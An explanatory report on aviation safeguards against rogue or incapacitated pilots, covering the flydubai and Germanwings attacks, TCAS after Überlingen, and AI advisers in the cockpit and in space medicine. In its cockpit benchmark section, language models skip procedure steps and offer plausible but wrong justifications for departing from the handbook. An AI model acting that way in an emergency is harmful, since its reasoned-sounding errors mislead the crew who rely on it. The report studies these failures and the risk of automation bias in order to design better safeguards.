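On 6 December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), which represents workers including cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers, joined the pilots' campaign. In *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the ITF's aviation director says that AI should support a crew of two, not replace either pilot. EASA's policy is the same for the next few years. If the equipment works, EASA would then consider letting one pilot sleep, but the unions would still oppose this.

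## The flydubai attack and pilots who intend harm

Flying with two pilots relies on each to save the aircraft if the other cannot fly. On 30 September 2026, an airliner went into a steep dive after its co-pilot attacked the captain with an axe. A system built for incapacitated crews would probably not have stopped him, because he was awake, trained and able to switch it off.

### Flydubai Flight 1073

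Flydubai is a low-cost airline owned by Dubai. Its Flight 1073 to Tel Aviv, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, carried 174 passengers, most of them Israelis. The Indian Express gives the following times, based on Associated Press reporting and Flightradar24 tracking data.

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:05 | The aircraft takes off from Dubai. |
| 5:21:09 | It begins to descend from about 34,000 feet. |
| 5:22:40 | It reaches 16,600 feet. |
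| 5:23 | It has climbed back to 21,725 feet. |
| 5:24:29 | It is down to 15,000 feet, and stays there until the approach. |
| 5:28 | The transponder sends 7700, the general emergency code. |
| 5:35 | The code changes to 7500, for unlawful interference such as a hijacking. |
| 6:28 | The code changes back to 7700. |
| 6:58 | The aircraft lands at Tabuk in north-western Saudi Arabia. |

Other reports describe a faster dive. Khaleej Times' *Flydubai reserves further comment as probe into FZ1073 'terrorist act' continues* (2026) cites Flightradar24 data showing a loss of more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds. Both accounts can be true if most of the descent happened in one part of the 91 seconds.

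The captain, Smit Machchhar, felt a heavy blow to the back of his head and at first thought something catastrophic had happened to the aircraft. In his account in Khaleej Times' *'Missing' oxygen masks, landing with a damaged rudder* (2026), he managed to open the cockpit door, but the attacker shut it. From the floor he reached the door control again, and this time people got in.

A passenger pulled the co-pilot out of the cockpit and others helped to restrain him. Daniel Schlichter, sitting in the second row, told the Associated Press that a flydubai pilot travelling as a passenger climbed over the people struggling to reach the controls. A second travelling pilot joined him and they closed the door. The two were aboard only because they were due to fly the aircraft back from Tel Aviv. Airlines do not carry spare pilots on flights this short, according to Khaleej Times' *Flydubai Tel Aviv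 flight diversion* (2026).

News outlets initially reported that the weapon was a knife, but on 3 October the Attorney-General of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) identified it as the cockpit's crash axe, a tool for breaking through panels in an emergency. People also claimed online that a plumber had landed the aircraft, but the plumber, Yaniv Hayun, told Reuters that he had held the controls briefly and that a pilot had landed it.

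Part of the rudder tore away during the dive, but the pilots could still control pitch, roll and engine power. The cabin kept its pressure, so the oxygen masks did not drop, and an automatic descent triggered by low cabin pressure, like Garmin's, would not have started.

### What the investigators found

The UAE's Attorney-General published findings on 9 October. According to Republic World's *Flydubai Co-Pilot Planned 9/11-Style Suicide Attack on Tel Aviv Airport* (2026), the co-pilot, a 29-year-old Omani, had planned to seize the aircraft and crash it into the passenger terminal at Tel Aviv's Ben Gurion Airport. He reportedly confessed that he had gone into aviation with such an attack in mind. He joined flydubai in January 2026 after working for two other airlines, and used two earlier flights to Tel Aviv to learn the route. Flydubai's recruitment checks had shown no sign of his views.

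*flydubai incident* (Pavithran, 2026) adds that he confessed in his lawyer's presence and said he had acted alone. These remain allegations, and prosecutors were still looking for accomplices. Saudi Arabia opened a separate accident investigation but does not appear to have published a report by early December.

Accounts differ on how the cockpit door was opened. The Attorney-General says one of the travelling pilots saw it opening and closing oddly and entered with the access code. The captain says he opened it himself. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since the door would have looked odd from the cabin if the captain kept opening it and the attacker kept shutting it. But it is still unclear whether the code would have worked without the captain's help, which matters for any flight on which the innocent pilot is unconscious.

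The dive is also hard to explain. The alleged plan required the aircraft to reach Ben Gurion, yet it dived while still over an hour from landing anywhere. The co-pilot may have given up the plan when the captain resisted, or one of them may have pushed the control column during the struggle. The flight data recorder should show how the controls moved, and the voice recorder may show why. Software aboard would have had only the control movements, which are not enough to identify which pilot was trying to save the aircraft.

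### Germanwings Flight 9525

The last comparable case in Europe was on 24 March 2015, when the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard (Payne and Wissenbach, *Airline-Chefs zu Flydubai-Vorfall*, 2026). He set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. During the descent, which took about ten minutes, controllers called without an answer and the captain tried to break down the door.

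Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. On the Germanwings flight, the door protected the attacker from everyone who could have stopped him. It nearly did the same on the flydubai flight, but the captain was inside the cockpit and could open it.

This supports European regulators' recommendation after Germanwings to keep two people in the cockpit at all times. It is also a better argument against extended minimum-crew operations than the American pilots' union's examples, because both attacks began in cruise, when those operations would leave one pilot alone in the cockpit. A bunk inside the secure area would at least put the resting pilot on the cockpit side of the door, but a sleeping pilot would be as easy to surprise as Captain Machchhar was.

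### Who can cancel?

A hostile pilot can answer every prompt from a system built for incapacitated crews. If the system activates anyway, he can cancel it as easily as an honest pilot can. Removing the override would stop him, but it would leave an honest crew defenceless against a fault like the one on the 737 MAX.

The trade-off depends on how often each problem arises. Let a be the chance that a pilot tries to crash a given flight, and q the share of such attempts that the system stops. Let e be the chance that it seizes control from an honest crew by mistake, and d the share of those mistakes that end in a crash. If all crashes count equally, the system saves more aircraft than it destroys only when

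a × q > e × d.

Suppose that a pilot somewhere tries this once every five years, and that airlines make 40 million flights a year. Then a is one in 200 million. If the system stops half of the attempts and one mistaken takeover in a hundred ends in a crash, mistaken takeovers must be rarer than one in four million flights for the system to prevent more crashes than it causes. Even at that rate, about a hundred honest crews would lose control of their aircraft for every attack stopped.

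These inputs are guesses, but the formula shows the effect of the override. If any pilot can override the system, d is very small because honest crews cancel its mistakes, and q is very small because attackers cancel its rescues. Without an override, both rise. A useful safeguard has to raise q much more than d, and the proposals differ mainly in how they try to do this.

### Boeing's uninterruptible autopilot

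In 2006 Boeing patented an "uninterruptible" autopilot. According to Mint, an Indian business newspaper, the system would detect a security breach, cut the pilots off from the controls and hand the aircraft to a certified pilot on the ground through an encrypted satellite link. Whoever defined a breach, years before the flight, would therefore have decided when the pilots should be cut off.

The design's one advantage is that it locks out everyone aboard, so it does not need to identify the honest pilot. But it still needs a trigger. If the trigger were violence against the cockpit door, the system would probably have stopped the Germanwings flight's descent while there was still plenty of height, even though the person hitting the door was the captain.

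With the same trigger, any passenger who kicked the door hard enough could take control of the aircraft away from its crew. A button would avoid this, but an attacker who strikes from behind may leave nobody able to press it. Captain Machchhar reached the door control twice, so he might have been able to press a button too.

On the flydubai flight, whether the system helped would have depended on when it locked the controls. If it had locked them at the first blow, the aircraft might have flown on undamaged while the fight continued. If it had locked them after the dive, two fit pilots would have been unable to fly an aircraft that was missing part of its rudder. Someone on the ground would have had to control it without being able to see the damage, using an autopilot designed for an intact aircraft.

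Such a system would also be difficult to fit to the 737 MAX. On a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send electronic signals to a computer, which can in principle ignore them. The 737 MAX still connects its control columns to the elevators largely through cables and hydraulics, so software cannot simply ignore a pilot who is pushing on the column.

### Control from the ground

A person on the ground could instead decide when to take over. This replaces the crude trigger with human judgement, but that person has to be well informed and decide quickly. The flydubai aircraft sent its first emergency code nearly seven minutes after the dive began, and the hijacking code seven minutes after that. By then the aircraft had long been level at 15,000 feet.

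The hijacking code then stayed on for 53 minutes, apparently mostly or entirely after the two travelling pilots had taken over. A ground operator who relied on the code would have taken control from the rescuers. Even passengers a few metres from the cockpit were unsure about the two men. Schlichter said he worried for about 45 minutes that they were hijackers, until they announced the landing at Tabuk.

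Ground control would have had a better chance of saving the Germanwings flight. Its descent lasted ten minutes, long enough for an operator to see that the aircraft was descending towards mountains without permission and that nobody was answering the radio. The operator would not have needed to know why, since someone else has to stop the descent whether the pilot has fainted or wants to crash. The difficult exception is a healthy crew that is making an emergency descent after losing cabin pressure and may be too busy to talk. Interfering with them could turn an emergency they had under control into a disaster.

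It would also be hard to agree on who should hold this power. The flydubai aircraft belonged to an Emirati airline, carried mostly Israeli passengers and came down in Saudi Arabia. The airline and the governments of all three countries could each have claimed the right to take control, or to refuse it to the others.

Security is the greatest weakness. ПРАЙМ's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the risk of hacking as the reason no passenger aircraft has such a system. Encryption can stop strangers from sending commands, but not an authorised operator who means harm. The reinforced cockpit door likewise can't stop a pilot who means harm, but a ground operator could endanger far more aircraft than one pilot could.

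On the figures assumed above, a perfect system of this kind would save one aircraft every five years. A single intrusion that crashed ten aircraft would cancel 50 years of that benefit.

An attacker could also jam the link. If losing the signal returned control to the cockpit, a hostile pilot with a jammer could regain control of the aircraft. If the cockpit controls stayed locked, nobody could fly the aircraft, so it would need a fully automatic landing system anyway, and a ground pilot would then add little.

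### Software that refuses to hit the ground

A much narrower safeguard would leave the pilots in control but prevent them from flying into terrain. It could use the same test as the F-16's Auto GCAS, which continually checks whether an escape manoeuvre would still clear the ground. The software would intervene automatically, according to limits that engineers and regulators had set in advance. It would not need a link to the ground or an assessment of the pilot's intentions.

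Airbus software already rejects commands that would exceed certain safety limits. Boeing's systems generally resist such commands, but a determined pilot can override them. These protections cover how the aircraft is flying but not where it is going. The Germanwings A320 had them, but they did not prevent the crash because a steady descent into a mountain stays within those limits.

Terrain protection without an off switch would have prevented that particular crash. But the co-pilot would still have been alone behind a locked door, and could have shut down the engines or tried something else. Circling above the Alps is not a safe end state. The protection would have gained time, perhaps hours, but the captain would still have needed a way to get back into the cockpit.

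The software would probably have done nothing on the flydubai flight. A fall of 14,000 feet in 30 seconds is about 142 metres per second, which means a dive of roughly 35 degrees at an assumed speed of 250 metres per second. Under the formula given for the F-16, with three seconds to roll level and a 2.5g pull-up, recovery would have to begin by about 1,180 metres (3,900 feet) above the ground. People stopped the dive at 16,600 feet, well above the height at which the software would have had to act anywhere on that route. If they had failed, the software would have been a last defence, provided that the damaged aircraft could still make the manoeuvre.

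The alleged plan shows a more serious gap, because any such system has to let aircraft descend to runways, and airport terminals are close by. At a typical approach speed of 70 metres per second, an aircraft covers 500 metres in about seven seconds. Software could prevent aircraft from leaving the runway's approach path near the ground, but it would then depend on a precise position, and spoofing or a faulty map could make it block a proper landing. Crews who intend no harm also occasionally have to come down in a river or a field. An exception for aircraft without engine power would allow these landings, but a hostile pilot could trigger it by shutting the engines down.

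Terrain protection is still the most promising of these remedies. It can do less harm than a system that flies the whole aircraft, and nobody can use it to steer an airliner towards a target. It would need independent sensors and strictly limited commands, as the 737 MAX accidents showed.

Software already overrules conscious pilots, as when Auto GCAS pulls up an F-16 whose disoriented pilot thinks nothing is wrong. The dispute is about the off switch. One compromise is to require two people to operate it together, which would have prevented the Germanwings co-pilot from using it alone but still allowed the two travelling pilots on the flydubai flight to use it. This rule works badly for an honest pilot left alone by a colleague's collapse just as the protection malfunctions. A flight attendant might serve as the second person if there were time to fetch one. There usually would be time high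 above any runway, where honest crews also have the least reason to fly towards the ground, so it makes sense to apply the rule there first.

### After the attacker is overpowered

The day after the attack, C.S. Randhawa, president of the Federation of Indian Pilots, said the aircraft would have crashed without a third pilot (IANS, *Flydubai aircraft would have crashed without a third pilot*, 2026). He spoke before any official findings, but he was probably right, because the passengers had restrained one pilot and the other was badly hurt. Without the two travelling pilots, people with no training would have had to land a damaged airliner.

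At that point the flight had become an ordinary case of crew incapacitation, and an ordinary emergency system would have suited it. A button like Autoland's is useless while the attacker is free, because he knows how to cancel it, but he can't do so once several passengers are holding him down. Airliners do not have such a button, and the missing piece of rudder might have made one fail here, especially in a crosswind or during braking. But a system with an ordinary override could still save an aircraft after people have restrained the attacker, without the dangers of locking the crew out.

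### What Boeing plans

On 8 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing was taking deliberate crashes into account in designing its next generation of aircraft. According to ПРАЙМ's summary, Boeing's leaders were discussing them as one of the leading causes of fatal events in commercial aviation. Pilots would keep the final say over flying the new aircraft, but the onboard computers were expected to have new automated safeguards that could make accidental or deliberate crashes harder to cause. Boeing declined to comment on preventing deliberate crashes, but said it supported proposals in Congress on pilots' mental health.

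m24.ru's *WSJ*, another Russian summary, presents the flydubai attack as the reason for the project. The passage that both summaries quote does not support this, and eight days is a very short time in which to plan a safeguard for a new aircraft.

If pilots keep final authority, a determined one can still crash the aircraft, so the safeguards could at most slow him down. The delay helps only if someone else can reach the controls. Captain Machchhar needed only enough time to open a door, and he would have had it at a safer height if the aircraft had resisted a steep dive for another minute. The Germanwings captain had about ten minutes but could not get into the cockpit.

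### Airlines, pilots and regulators

Airline executives have mostly talked about the limits of prevention. In Arab News' *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack*, Michael O'Leary of Ryanair said it is very hard to make rules against "a mad person in a cockpit". He also opposed a blacklist of pilots and cabin crew, according to Világgazdaság's *Ryanair-vezér a FlyDubai-incidens után* (2026). Carsten Spohr, head of Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, said there was no absolute safety in the industry and called pilots' mental health screening robust. But that screening looks for illness, and the flydubai co-pilot is accused of carrying out a plan he had held for years.

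Sam Thomas, president of the pilots' association ALPA India, was equally doubtful, saying that very little can be done once a pilot decides to do wrong (Gupta, 2026, *Flydubai Cockpit Attack*). Sharath Panicker, a former Indian Air Force pilot, pointed out that the other pilot would normally notice an attempt to change the flight path through the autopilot panel. This is true of a quiet change like the one on the Germanwings flight, but only if the other pilot is in the cockpit and unhurt.

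The UAE's aviation regulator praised the captain, crew and passengers but declined to discuss details while the criminal investigation continued, according to Gulf News' *GCAA commends flydubai Captain Machchhar Smit, crew and passengers after FZ1073 incident*. Israel tightened vetting and nationality rules for crews on foreign airlines, according to Reuters' *Flydubai resumes flights to Israel halted after September pilot crash attempt* (2026), and flydubai's flights to Tel Aviv resumed on 3 December.

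A similar restriction had already failed once. Israel National News' *Following attempted terror attack* reports that flydubai had told Israel its scheduling system would keep pilots from countries without diplomatic relations with Israel off these flights. The airline assigned the Omani co-pilot anyway, and Israel's transport ministry never received the crew list. The new rules should prevent a repeat if Israel checks every list before departure, but they would not have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, a German flying for a German airline.

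## Systems that advise a working crew

An advisory system is safer than an emergency system in one respect, because a fit pilot can refuse bad advice. But pilots can also reject good advice or follow bad advice without checking it, and a tired or oxygen-starved pilot is probably more likely to make either mistake.

### Climb or descend

Airline pilots follow the collision avoidance system, TCAS, almost without question. It uses signals from other aircraft's transponders to detect when one is getting too close. It first calls "traffic, traffic", and the crew look for the other aircraft on a display. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken command to climb or descend. The pilot has five seconds to disconnect the autopilot and start the manoeuvre, though some Airbus aircraft can now fly it automatically.

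When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate their advice. *Schlussbericht BER1315/HLX3680*, a Swiss accident investigation report from the Büro für Flugunfalluntersuchungen, describes an encounter in which this worked. One crew reported a TCAS climb and the other a TCAS descent, and their paths crossed 14 seconds after the second report.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft carrying two were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

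| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend. |
| 36 | The Tupolev begins to descend. At the same moment, TCAS tells its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. |
| 33 | A pilot in the Tupolev points out that TCAS is commanding a climb. The captain answers that the controller is guiding them down. |
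| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent. The controller, busy with another aircraft, does not take it in. |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

All 71 people died. Either piece of advice would probably have saved them if both crews had followed it. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Following the TCAS commands would also have prevented it. After five seconds to react, each aircraft would have had 31 seconds to climb or descend at the commanded 1,500 feet per minute. Each would have moved 775 feet in opposite directions, putting roughly 1,550 feet between them.

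TCAS can reverse its advice when a crew does the opposite of what it commands. To prevent it from reversing too often, its designers allowed a reversal only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two aircraft were descending at nearly the same altitude, so they never met that condition.

The controller was working alone at two desks because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. The visual alert that would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision was also off, and nobody had told him. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

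The Tupolev's crew had reason to think that the controller's instructions took priority over TCAS. Their operations manual called correct execution of controllers' instructions one of the most important means of avoiding collisions, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. ICAO's own procedures allowed pilots to use their "best judgement" when TCAS commanded a manoeuvre. American rules already put TCAS first, according to Albright (2012). Albright also describes a near-collision over Japan 17 months earlier, involving two aircraft with 677 people aboard, in which a controller had also contradicted TCAS.

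In October 2002 BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003, and pilots must now follow the advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

Such a rule takes away most of the pilot's discretion, which is odd for an advisory system, but it is right in this case because the pilot has no better information. At night, neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height well by eye, and the controller could not see the TCAS instructions. TCAS also handles a single narrow problem, using written rules that engineers can test over millions of simulated encounters. Pilots would have much less reason to obey a learned system that advises on many kinds of problems.

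### Air-Guardian: watching where the pilot looks

Air-Guardian, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a learned system that compares what the pilot is looking at with what a neural network is relying on. Yin, Chahine and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, describe how it works:

1. A camera, or a simulator, supplies the network with the view ahead. The network has learned to fly by imitating recordings of expert flights, and proposes its own control commands.
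2. A second calculation traces those commands back through the network to find which parts of the image influenced them most. The result is a saliency map, in which influential pixels have high weights.
3. An eye tracker records where the pilot is looking.
4. The software calculates the centre of each attention pattern. For the network, this is the average position of all the pixels, each counted according to its weight.
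5. If the two centres are close together, the pilot keeps control. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the network takes over.

In symbols, each centre is d = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ, where xᵢ is the position of a pixel and wᵢ its weight. (The inequality in the paper's printed takeover formula points the wrong way, but the text is clear.)

This system does more than advise, because it takes control from a pilot who is awake. Its advantage is that it may act earlier than Auto GCAS, which intervenes only when a crash is seconds away. A pilot who is staring at the wrong thing may need help well before then.

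In the main test, six people without training in the task flew a simulated aircraft through a canyon, ten times with the guardian and ten times without. They crashed on 46 per cent of flights without the guardian and 23 per cent with it, a statistically significant difference. Six people also flew a real drone towards a red camping chair, eight times with the guardian and eight times without. With the guardian, their average top speed fell from 1.56 to 1.10, and their average maximum deviation from a straight line fell from 1.03 to 0.86 (the paper gives no units). For part of the drone work, a network that imitated a pilot replaced the eye tracker.

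These results show that the combination flew better than untrained people did, but not that comparing attention was the reason. A competent network that took over at random moments, or one that flew the whole way, might also have halved the crashes. Testing both would have shown whether comparing attention mattered. Yin and colleagues chose untrained people because the network was no better than a professional pilot, so the benefit for an airline crew is unknown.

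They also acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee safety, since nothing checks the pilot's commands while the two attention patterns agree. A subtly incapacitated pilot may look straight at the runway and still misjudge the height. The system could also take control from a pilot who looks away because of smoke or an aircraft that the network has missed, just when a human is most useful.

A less intrusive design directs the crew's attention without operating the controls. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), operators of simulated drones worked with an eye tracker that triggered visual cues to draw their attention to the right place. They performed better than in a session without cues, although 88 per cent of them did not notice the cues. The cues were unobtrusive, but operators cannot decide to distrust a cue they do not notice.

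### Language models and the emergency checklist

A language model could in principle help with any problem that a crew can describe in words. Early aviation tests of these models consisted mostly of questions about regulations, maintenance and aircraft systems, and answering them shows little about whether a model can work through an emergency. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated cockpit in which the model has to operate the switches.

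The model plays the pilot monitoring, who watches the instruments and works the systems while a colleague flies. It can read gauges, change settings, and look up weather and regulations. The 73 tasks cover emergencies such as engine failures, fires and electrical faults in two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. Software alone grades the answers, using rules drawn from each aircraft's handbook that people had checked against the handbook's text. A run counts as a success only if the model reaches every required final setting and never breaks a safety rule, even briefly.

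Twelve models attempted each task three times. Five of them give an idea of the range:

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks right all three times | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| qwen3.7-max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

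Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what language models can do, and the pattern of errors is more useful. Two-thirds of the failed runs got everything critical right but left some other required setting wrong. The other third missed something critical, such as restarting the engine.

The models were also inconsistent, succeeding on some attempts and failing on others in 31 per cent of the combinations of model and task. Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failures by four models. In over half, the model had skipped or undone a step without explanation, which is the kind of slip human crews use written checklists to prevent. The model had often carried out the same step in another run.

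In 39 per cent of the failures, the model's output included a reason for departing from the handbook, and a busy pilot might accept some of these reasons. For example, one model left a standby battery off while restoring electrical power, and its stated reason was that the fire procedure had included switching it off. Another treated an active electrical fire warning as left over from a fire that was already out.

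Different models also made the same mistakes for the same reasons. On the 20 tasks where this was most common, better models improved much less than they did elsewhere. The best model succeeded 40 per cent of the time on those tasks, compared with 80 per cent on other tasks that weaker models had found equally hard. An airline that used a second language model to check the first would gain less protection than it might expect, because both could make the same mistake.

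The test was harder than real use in one way, because the models had no access to the emergency procedures and had to rely on memory. A real assistant would have the handbook, which should remove many of the reasoned departures, but a model that omits a step it has learned may also omit one it has just been given. The test was easier in other ways, because nobody fell ill, the other pilot did all the flying, and the instruments never gave false readings as they did on the 737 MAX.

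The safest use of such a model today is probably to find the right checklist and display it word for word, while ordinary software reads the switch positions and ticks off each completed step. The first officer on Lion Air 610 took more than a minute to find a checklist, and even a fallible assistant might have found a better one faster.

### A doctor's assistant for astronauts

A crew on the way to Mars cannot get immediate advice from a doctor on Earth. *Comprehensive Review of Nystagmus and Vertigo Diagnostics* cites a communication delay of 40 minutes and a NASA model that gives priority to 119 medical conditions. NASA and Google have therefore been developing the Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant. In *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space*, Kelly (2025) describes it as a proof of concept for crews who are out of contact with medical experts.

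The team took an openly available language model and trained it further on space medicine. *Intelligent Systems to Support Crew Health and Performance During Earth-Independent Medical Operations*, from Ejenta, a company working on the project, describes an assistant made up of several specialised models, one of which can guide an untrained person through a kidney ultrasound. A consultation follows the order a doctor would use: medical history, physical examination, possible diagnoses and tests, and a plan of care. The Jerusalem Post reports that astronauts can use text, speech or images. The trial version ran in Google's cloud, so a version for Mars would need to run on a computer on board the spacecraft.

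In *Objective Structured Clinical Evaluation (OSCE) of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Clinical Decision*, Nelson, Al and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system that used Llama 3.1, a model Meta released in 2024. They used a form of examination designed for medical students, in which examiners score how a candidate handles a simulated patient. The system scored 74 per cent for flank pain, 80 per cent for ear pain and 88 per cent for an ankle injury. The three graders were an anaesthetist, an obstetrician, and an internal medicine specialist who was also an astronaut.

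The graders' scores correlated strongly, at between 0.74 and almost 1. This shows that they tended to find the same things better or worse, but one grader could still have been consistently more generous than another. The larger problem is that the three cases cover only a small part of the 119 conditions, and none was a heart attack or a stroke. The presentation also gives no score for an astronaut with ordinary medical training, with or without the assistant, which is the comparison a mission planner would need. Nelson and colleagues list as one of their lessons that the prompt, the written instructions given to the model, is everything. If so, a small change to those instructions would be a reason to repeat the test.

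*NASA Human Research Program's Continue Using of AI Technology to Mitigate Exploration Medical Risk* (Le, 2026) describes the assistant as still a proof of concept in May 2026. The team had connected a hand-held ultrasound scanner and tried it on a simulated mission. They were also arranging to use UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors consult, which should make the advice easier to check.

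There appears to be no public list of what the assistant may not do. Kelly writes that it helps a designated crew medical officer or flight surgeon make decisions, so it is not meant to treat anyone on its own authority. But Ejenta points out that the medical officer may be the patient, in which case a crewmate with much less training has to decide instead whether to follow the advice.

### Accepting wrong advice

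Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it against other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for it in students flying a simple simulated aircraft. All of them had reliable gauges, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem that the gauges showed, its users noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. Users also followed the aid's recommendation 65 per cent of the time when the gauges contradicted it.

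Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when it was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

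An advisory system's good record makes this worse. If the system is right 99 times in 100, checking its advice is nearly always wasted effort, so a crew will sensibly check less.

### Ignoring correct advice

The Tupolev's crew made the opposite mistake. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors make it too. Fifty American doctors worked on written cases, half of them with GPT-4, a model now long out of date. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent, those without it scored 74, and the model alone scored about 90. The doctors using GPT-4 had better answers in front of them, or could have got them by asking differently, but they mostly kept their own.

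Trainee doctors interviewed in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a German study, said they formed their own diagnosis before using a language model to check it, which may explain this. One said of the model's ideas, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded". Diagnosing first is a good defence against automation bias, but it also makes a correct suggestion easier to dismiss.

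Telling a crew to trust the system more makes them less likely to reject good advice but more likely to follow bad advice. Telling them to trust it less has the opposite effect. To improve their decisions overall, a change has to help them tell good advice from bad.

### Losing the skill

A crew can judge advice only if it can do at least part of the work itself. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors were experienced specialists, yet within months the share of these examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the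 fall.

Relying on automation seems to weaken pilots' thinking more than their handling of the aircraft. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Pilots need these skills to notice when an advisory system is wrong.

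### Four remedies

**Stated confidence.** An advisory system can show its confidence in its advice. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a simulator study of icing. Pilots who saw the system's changing confidence had fewer stalls and abandoned wrong advice sooner than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate. For a language model, a designer could run the same problem three times and mark any step on which the runs differ. That would expose many of the random omissions in the cockpit benchmark, but none of the errors that a model makes every time.

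Explanations may not help a crew catch bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. The model that left the standby battery off also gave a fluent reason. A reference to the exact line of the handbook would be more useful than an explanation, since the crew can check it in seconds.

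**Confirmation before action.** In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made people either commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's or wait for the machine's answer. These designs reduced blind acceptance more than explanations did, but people liked them least. A plain "confirm" button requires much less thought, and a crew may come to press it the way the driver at Jumperkine pressed his. It would help, for example, if the pilot had to name the engine to be shut down instead of just agreeing to the adviser's choice.

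*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach in a simulator and found that recent practice mattered more than total experience. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse. Because the study compared different groups of pilots, it does not show how much practice restores a lost skill, but it supports having crews practise regularly without the advisory system. Crews should also practise with a system that is sometimes wrong, because otherwise they may meet their first bad recommendation in a real emergency.

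Each of these remedies adds work, and a TCAS alert leaves no time for any of them. They suit decisions that can wait a minute or more, such as a diversion or a diagnosis.

### When a weakened crew agrees to everything

All four remedies also depend on a crew that can think clearly. A pilot who is short of oxygen or has been awake for 20 hours may confirm whatever appears on the screen, in which case the advisory system is making the decisions even though its formal authority has not changed. Such a pilot may also disregard good advice, as the Helios captain did.

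*Adaptive Cockpit*, Bertucci and Carey's development plan for a cockpit that helps a stressed pilot, considers two ways of sharing authority. Under management by consent, the system acts only after the pilot agrees. Under management by exception, it acts unless the pilot objects. The difference is small for a fit pilot, but if the pilot is unconscious, the first system does nothing and the second does everything it proposes. Silence counts as approval under management by exception, but with a vigilance device it counts as a sign that something is wrong with the driver. A cockpit that used both would have to give one of those meanings priority.

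Bertucci and Carey want such a cockpit to detect stress with 90 per cent accuracy and less than 5 per cent false positives. At a 5 per cent rate, a system that assessed the pilot once a minute would make three false detections an hour. That might be tolerable if each one only simplified the display, but it would be far too many if each one gave the software more authority.

Designers differ on when software should take control from a working crew. Mint notes that airliner software does not take control from a conscious pilot. Air-Guardian takes over as soon as attention diverges. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a compromise for the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in which software blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to keep the aircraft within safety limits. The system completed all 14 flight tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed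 against the limits. This approach does not require establishing whether the pilot is fit, but it works only where engineers can define the limits in advance, which nobody can do for a diagnosis or a choice of airport.

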